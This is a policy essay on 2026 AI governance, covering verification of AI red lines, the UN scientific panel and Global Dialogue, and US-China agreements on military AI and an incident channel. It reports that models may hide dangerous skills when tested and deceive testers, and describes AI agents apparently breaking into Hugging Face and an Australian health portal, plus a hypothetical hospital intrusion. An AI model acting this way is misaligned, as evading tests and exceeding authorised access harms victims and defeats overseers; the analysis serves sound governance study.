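The case against the campaign is that it may secure prohibitions without the means to enforce them. The Global Call asks for "clear and verifiable" lines and suggests an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the leading powers would find inspections the hardest part to accept, so negotiators looking for agreement would be tempted to drop them first. A government could then sign, take credit for signing and continue the prohibited work in secret, while honest parties complied.

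Supporters of stricter limits share this worry. Fortune (2026) reported that AI company employees asked in a July 2026 letter for tools that could show whether a slowdown was really happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Yet the methods that work best today count chips and find large data centres. They would not detect a breach of any of the three candidate lines, because a model that copies itself, poses as a person or advises a general on nuclear targets uses no more electricity than one that doesn't.

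The comparison with autonomous weapons supports only part of this criticism. The Geneva talks failed to produce a binding rule mainly because Russia and the United States did not want one, not because inspectors could not examine a munition. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet armies have not adopted the weapon. A government has little reason to cheat on a promise that requires it to give up almost nothing, so an unverified red line on nuclear launch could still be useful.

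The criticism is much stronger for self-replication and for any ban on superintelligence, because anyone who cheated successfully might gain a great deal. Campaigners may hope to secure the prohibition now and add inspections later, but states tried that with biological weapons, and the ban still has no inspectors after more than 50 years.

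## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has no power to adopt rules, although supporters of red lines hoped that governments would define some there in July 2026. The General Assembly designed it as a place for governments and others to talk, and set up a separate panel of scientists to give them reliable evidence.

### The resolution and the 40 experts

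In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set the terms for both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

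The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or from the same employer, excludes UN staff, and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The United States and China together have a tenth of the seats, although they have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

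In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have stopped the appointments.

The resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies, and diplomats widened this exclusion during drafting. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. By late June 2025 the draft applied the phrase to the resolution itself, and by mid-July it also applied it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, as the final version does. The Panel could have argued under the second draft that it was free to study weapons, but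 it can't under the final version.

Governments also disagreed about how independent the scientists should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. Nearly everyone wanted to protect it from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. Excluding such people would also have had a drawback, because 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector.

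### What the Panel found about control

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. A full assessment will follow in 2027, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page says the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

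The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds no guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and it explains why existing checks might miss a problem. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may also hide a dangerous skill if it recognises that it is being tested. Tests of a single agent can't show what many agents will do together, a limitation that mattered in the attack on Hugging Face later that month.

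The Panel found that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It suggests that people concentrate on uncertain cases, ethical judgments and work that nobody can yet check automatically. But regulators have not defined "human oversight" in measurable terms, with clear expectations about when a person should intervene, whether that person can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable. Delegates in Geneva have had similar trouble defining "human control" over weapons.

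The Panel also worries that AI systems are helping to build their successors. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than human researchers on work that took up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel regards these results as a minimum because systems have improved since. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder, though the Panel does not estimate how likely that is.

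Much of the preliminary report is about what scientists do not know. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence of whether they work, so the report gives governments little help in choosing which safety rules to copy. Studies of AI's effect on employment also disagree. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

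Some of the evidence about control is also thinner than the conclusions suggest. The governance chapter cites one paper, from 2015, for its statement that reliable methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped. Newer research cited elsewhere in the report, on deception and on models that recognise tests, supports this statement, which is probably right. But a sceptical government could reasonably ask for a fuller account. The Panel says that its members broadly agree and that none has to endorse every point, so a government that dislikes a finding can suppose that some experts disagreed with it.

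Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants saw views on AI risks converging, partly because the Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report identify many of the same risks. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel and is lead author of the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites for several of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma.

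### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries. By either count, far more governments took part than in the talks on autonomous weapons.

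The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent six months consulting governments and others, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was building capacity, meaning access to chips, data and skills, while most other groups put safety first. Governments' preference is understandable, since by a UN estimate 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The two priorities also overlap, because a government that can't test a model has to take the developer's word that it is safe.

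Secretary-General Guterres named four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The main powers emphasized different things. The American representative spoke about adoption and growth, while Roberto Viola, the European Commission's head of digital policy, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China had voted for the Panel's members, but within two weeks of the Dialogue it hosted the signing ceremony for its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

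The resolution leaves the record of each session to the co-chairs, so states did not negotiate the summary that López and Tammsaar published afterwards. CADE reports that the summary's recurring themes were AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. No delegation could delete a point it disliked, the way Russia deleted "negotiate" from the autonomous weapons mandate in November. Because delegations did not have to accept the summary, it is better evidence of what people said in Geneva than of what their governments would agree to.

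### The design beside the weapons talks

| | CCW talks | Panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the findings | The chair drafts and delegations amend | Experts write the Panel's reports; the co-chairs summarise the Dialogue |
| Who can block them | Any party | No single government |
| Mandate to negotiate | To elaborate an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 | None in 2026; consultations on "common understandings" in 2027 |
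| Military uses | The whole subject | Excluded |
| Civil society | Observers, whose presence one party can obstruct | Included by the resolution |

The Panel used its freedom from government vetoes later in 2026, when it criticised OpenAI's security in a brief on the Hugging Face attack. If every government had needed to approve the brief, the United States could have delayed it or asked for milder wording. This freedom is easier to protect when no state has to act on what the scientists write.

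The two sets of talks leave a gap because the CCW's group has no standing scientific panel and the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study weapons. The boundary depends on who uses a technology, so the preliminary report discusses AI that finds flaws in software, which is useful to both armies and banks, but leaves out what armies might do with it. It covers terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons, but not governments that might do the same. Guterres told the Panel's members at their first meeting that AI would shape peace and security (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), but they can study only part of that subject. The exclusion may have made it easier for military powers to accept the resolution without a vote, but it also means a system under military control could be as hard to supervise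 as OpenAI's agents and still fall outside the Panel's work.

Civil society has a more secure place in the Dialogue than in the CCW, although CCW delegates are writing a text that might become law. Russia has repeatedly objected to observers at CCW meetings, whereas the resolution opens the Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders". According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, the co-chairs invited these stakeholders, as well as states, to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. More than 1,000 organisations attended. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions, but want formal ways for its evidence to shape the Dialogue's priorities.

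### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, gives governments much more influence over its reports. Governments agree on the outline, and scientists then write a full report that may run to thousands of pages. Experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, delegates from up to 195 governments meet the scientists and go through a short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects to the wording, so a government can often get an accurate statement removed. Inserting a false one is hard because the scientists can refuse a sentence that contradicts the full report.

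In Berlin in 2014, some governments objected to figures that showed emissions for groups of countries sorted by income. The figures were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report. They were accurate, but they had obvious implications for who should cut emissions.

In return, a government that has accepted every line will find it awkward to dismiss the science when it negotiates, though this does not always prevent it from doing so. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report.

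Approval also takes time. Oweke says that the climate panel's cycle lasts six to seven years and that approval has become harder as the subject has become more political. AI changes too fast for a cycle that long. The UN's AI panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, systems would handle tasks more than a thousand times longer after six years. With annual reports, task length would still grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 from one report to the next, which is a lot for a government to absorb.

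Line-by-line approval would probably hurt the AI panel for now. The United States opposed the panel's appointment and would have a motive and the means to delay the panel's reports. Such approval would also tempt governments to remove passages that resemble policy advice. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, yet the preliminary report says that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems".

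The parties to the ozone treaty commission regular scientific assessments but do not approve the text line by line. They can then use the findings to tighten limits under the treaty's voting rules. The assessments have been useful without line-by-line approval partly because they go to a body with the power to act on them, whereas the AI panel presents its reports to a Dialogue that lacks that power.

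### Two predictions for 2027

Supporters of the Panel predict that shared evidence will narrow disputes between governments. UN News (2026) quoted Guterres as saying at the launch of the preliminary report, "We can no longer say we did not know." A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the "high degree of scientific consensus" that experts from different countries had reached in a short time. The Panel's American, Chinese and Russian members agreed, at least broadly, that current methods of control are inadequate. But they serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit their governments.

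The weapons talks offer little support for this hope. Delegates in Geneva argued about whether a person must approve an attack and whether to use the word "negotiate", and better data on loitering munitions would not have settled either question. The climate panel's record is only a little more encouraging. Its first report, in 1990, helped governments agree on a climate convention in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then.

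Evidence could matter more for frontier AI, because governments disagree about the size of the danger. In the earlier example of two rival states, one sceptical government was enough to make both race, so evidence that convinced it could make an agreement possible. But the preliminary report does not estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and the science may not support an estimate. The Panel is more likely to narrow disputes over particular facts, such as how often AI agents deceive their testers, than disputes over who should slow down.

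Critics predict that the Dialogue will become another talking forum. Aneja and Gupta argue that it lacks the authority to turn discussion into commitments, and that researchers and civil society had already documented many of the harms it discussed. The session produced a summary, although Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* had reported beforehand that the process was meant to produce tangible outcomes. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

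The timetable alone makes it hard for the Dialogue to be anything more. If two days allowed 12 hours of speeches, 163 delegations would have less than four and a half minutes each, with no time left for other participants. The CCW's group has usually met for ten days a year. Still, the first session is weak evidence for the critics' view, because the resolution did not call for an agreed outcome. The autonomous weapons talks also began with informal meetings, and states set up a formal working group after three years.

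The second session will be a better test, because its co-chairs have to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. Once governments have to agree on a text, those that want little can ask for weaker wording, as they do in the CCW. They would have less power than they do there, because the Assembly can vote, as it did on the Panel's members. But the co-chairs will probably look for a text that everyone can accept, and the United States has already shown that it is willing to be outvoted. The resolution does not guarantee any sessions after 2027, and it leaves the future of both bodies to the Assembly session that opens in September of that year.

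| Prediction | Evidence for it by the 2027 session | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence will narrow disputes | American and Chinese officials describe a particular danger in the same terms, cite the Panel and argue mainly about remedies | Governments reject the Panel's findings, or quote only the parts that suit them |
| The Dialogue will become a talking forum | The common understandings repeat the Compact, with no new tasks or money | Governments agree on a task with a deadline, such as a shared format for incident reports or funds for testing centres |

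Attendance will be weak evidence for or against either prediction, and so will a decision to continue the Dialogue, since governments often renew forums that place no obligations on them. The test of shared evidence will be less reliable if the Panel publishes its next report shortly before the session, as it did in 2026, because delegations will have had only weeks to read it. They will have had ten months with the preliminary report, so a fairer test is whether they use that one, and especially whether a government that had played down the problem of control changes its position.

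## Narrow agreements between the United States and China

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during the annual Asia-Pacific summit and agreed on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point, and both governments also said they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that the two countries had never agreed on this before and that the meeting followed months of resistance.

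### The sentence agreed in Lima

The United States, Britain and France had made such a promise in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China and Russia to match it. Broader talks were going badly. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2023 that their officials would discuss AI, but the officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans wanted to talk about the misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

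The Lima sentence is narrower than the 2022 promise, which covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so it would allow AI to provide the warning and advice in the earlier example of a president with eight minutes to decide. Neither government defined human control or offered a way to verify it.

The Soviet Union reportedly built a system, known as Perimeter, to launch nuclear weapons after its leaders had been killed. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Even this system might comply with a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, because a person would still decide whether to launch, although the system would determine who made that decision and when.

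These gaps made the sentence easier to accept, and so did its low cost, since neither president wanted to hand the decision to a machine. If China secretly automated its launch decision, the United States would be in more danger, but mostly not because it had kept its own promise. By the earlier formula, *g* / (*g* + *L*), if being cheated cost a government only a tenth of what the agreement was worth, signing would make sense up to a 91% chance of cheating. The missing verification therefore mattered much less than it would for a limit on training AI models. (A government that thought automatic retaliation deterred attacks better would expect to lose more from being cheated.)

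The promise also concerned a single act, so the two sides did not have to define "autonomous weapon" or "frontier model". Only two governments had to agree on the wording.

### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University commentators thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels for consultation would achieve.

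Reuters reported plans for an official dialogue on AI on 21 July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, and they expected more American controls on Chinese AI regardless.

Treasury secretary Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng then met for 12 hours in New York on 20 September. The next day, Bessent announced that they had "formalized something called the USA-China AI Dialogues", according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. He also wanted an "incident line" for constant communication, and common protocols for the worst threats, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

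By the end of that week, after Xi's visit to the White House, the US government had renamed the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It announced that the dialogue would meet again by November and that the two countries would have a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But two days after Berkowitz's report, Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, quoted China's commerce ministry as announcing an "AI dialogue" and a channel for "AI-related incidents".

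The difference may just be a courtesy to Trump, who prefers the term "superintelligence", since American officials use it for all kinds of AI. But it could matter if someone has to decide which incidents the channel covers. Read literally, "superintelligence" would exclude every agent that has caused trouble so far, while "AI-related incident" could include a driverless taxi crash.

The dialogue's forum may be more important. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and He lead those consultations, so the dialogue has senior officials who already meet often and want to keep trade stable. But neither commands armed forces or regulates AI laboratories. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, much as arms sales to Taiwan interrupted the nuclear talks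 in 2024. The two governments had extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027.

The White House also set a limit on the dialogue. Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI at the UN a year earlier, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward" such governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What came out of Shenzhen

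On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would take the dialogue further. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were arguing over the mandate on autonomous weapons. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. He described it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

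- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are very different promises. The broadest version would prohibit a loitering munition from choosing which tank to attack unless a person approved the target, because that choice is a military decision. Under the narrowest version, a general could order an offensive with 5,000 such munitions, because a human had launched the operation.

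The narrow version fits American policy much better. In March the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control", and on 30 September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The United States probably did not accept a stricter rule from Xi than the one it was resisting in Geneva that same week.

The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm a rule about military operations. Both governments published the same sentence in Lima, whereas the most specific wording in Shenzhen came from Bessent, the Treasury secretary,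 in a television interview.

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted moderate regulations for safety. He added that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, issued in Shenzhen the same day, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

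News reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue or the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected, and they do not say whether the incident channel has opened. Officials may have met without announcing it, since such work often happens in private.

Competition between the two countries went on as before. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent remotely in other countries. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

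### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian company breaks into a Wuhan hospital's network and locks staff out of patients' records, though nobody at the company intended this. Chinese investigators see an attack from American servers and have to decide whether it was an accident.

For the channel to help, the company must first notice what its agent has done and tell the US government. Officials then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. If it is, a designated office tells China what happened and what the company is doing to stop it. A Chinese office acknowledges the message, compares it with evidence from the hospital and replies, perhaps with a request for technical details. Specialists who spoke to VOA made suggestions for most of these steps, but the governments have published no procedure.

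| Step | Suggestions so far | Still undecided in public |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Both governments require large AI companies to report serious incidents | Which companies, how quickly, and whether armed forces report too |
| Threshold | An agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country; serious physical or economic harm; a threat to national security | The definition of an incident |
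| Notifying office | Technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators; national leaders if nuclear command is affected | Who sends and receives messages, and at what hours |
| Response | Agreed protocols for the main dangers | How soon to reply, what evidence to share, who stops the agent |

Which incidents the two governments would report depends heavily on the threshold they choose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested notification when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Read literally, this would have required the United States to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would probably have excluded that attack but would include the hospital case. Stan reports that the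 United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which leaves a lot to each government's judgment.

Slow reporting is also a problem. OpenAI has said it did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those reports go to American authorities, who would then have to decide whether to tell China. In the hospital case, Chinese officials might have chosen their response long before any message arrived.

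A slow channel can be worse than none, because the country waiting for a message may take silence as evidence of an attack. Suppose Chinese investigators initially think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. They expect the United States to report 90% of accidents in time and to falsely report an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. If a message arrives, the probability of an accident rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If none arrives, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. Without the channel, it would have stayed at 50%.

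If American companies were so slow that they reported only 40% of accidents to Washington in time, the probability of an attack, given silence from Washington, would be about 46%. Officials in Beijing who still assumed that 90% were reported in time would be far too confident that they were under attack. Each government therefore needs a realistic idea of how well the other's domestic reporting works before it draws conclusions from silence.

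Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Bessent wants AI developers to be liable for what their agents do and rejects their requests for legal immunity. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to delay admitting those that happen. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations. A similar rule for AI could protect the report while leaving the company liable for the harm.

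Triolo thought a channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A message describing how the agent got in would help the hospital close the gap, but it might also show Chinese intelligence a way into other networks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings lists deliberate attacks as a separate category. These are even harder to handle through the channel, because no government will use it to announce its own attacks. A government might report an attack by criminals on its territory, if it could tell them apart from its own hackers.

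### The hotline and the rules for warships

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed to set up the link in June 1963. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the reader time to translate carefully, and operators tested the line every hour.

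The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war. An AI incident channel is meant to do something similar, but Johnson knew where his aircraft were and could order them back, whereas a president may know less about a company's AI agent than the people whose network it has entered.

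The United States and China already have hotlines, but they do not always work when needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China may refuse calls to show displeasure, or because it worries that an easy way to apologise encourages risky behaviour. A channel between technical offices would be less prone to such refusals than one between ministers, because an engineer's acknowledgement carries less political meaning.

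The agreement on incidents at sea that the American and Soviet navies signed in May 1972 went further than the hotline because it changed how the two navies operated day to day. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft had followed, buzzed and sometimes hit one another. The agreement required captains to keep clear of ships launching aircraft, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side, and to signal their intentions. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not require either navy to give up ships, and it did not cover submerged submarines. Serious incidents became rarer, though Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

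The naval agreement worked because both navies wanted to avoid accidents, captains obeyed orders, and a crew could see at once if the other ship broke the rules and respond in kind. The first condition probably holds for AI. The other two hold less well, because private companies run most AI agents, and a victim may take weeks to find an intruder and longer to identify its owner. An AI agreement might begin with rules for developers, such as keeping agents under test away from hospitals and power grids in either country and giving them an identifier that investigators can trace. Governments would have to impose those rules by law. Yearly meetings of engineers to review what had gone wrong would be easier to arrange and could start without such laws.

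### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Supporters of narrow deals can point to the timing of Cold War agreements. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests came less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, the day after the navies signed their agreement. Sisson thinks even a modest AI agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation.

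But the small agreements are unlikely to have caused the large ones, because talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 and negotiators spent more than two years on the 1972 arms limits. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis, and later a general wish to reduce tension, probably led to both kinds of agreement.

The history between the United States and China is less encouraging. In 1998 the two countries agreed on a presidential hotline and regular talks on safety at sea. Three years later an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. In 2014 the governments added non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. After 28 years of such steps, they still have no bilateral treaty limiting weapons.

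Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought September's results might be close to the limit of what the relationship allows because neither side wants to accept restraints. China is behind in AI, he says, but near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks that talking could help both governments understand the risks and could build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also has modest hopes, and calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit".

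The events of 2024 to 2026 give each view some support. The promise about nuclear weapons survived a change of American president, and two years after it was made, the new president discussed human control over military AI in general. The broader subject suggests progress, although the later promise is vaguer and rests on an interview. The two governments could also agree on each new subject without giving up a weapon, a chip or a training run. A limit on frontier models would require them to give up something they want, so their agreements so far are weak evidence of whether they would accept one.

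A better reason to expect narrow deals to help is that they require some of the same preparation as a larger agreement. To run an incident channel, each government must require companies to report incidents and have officials who understand the reports, and the two governments must agree on what counts as a serious incident. A larger agreement would need all of this too. If China and the United States did this work for the channel, they could start negotiating limits with working institutions and a record of how honestly the other side had reported. The channel would not give them inspectors or a count of each other's chips.

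Two-party agreements also have a drawback for other countries. Because only the United States and China were negotiating, Russia could not remove anything from what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen, but no other government could add anything either. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health portal. The two governments could later invite others to join the channel, or copy its procedures in agreements with them, which would be easier if they had written the procedures down.

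Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published definition of an incident would support the optimistic view more than another statement about human control, because each government would then be promising to report accidents it might prefer to hide.
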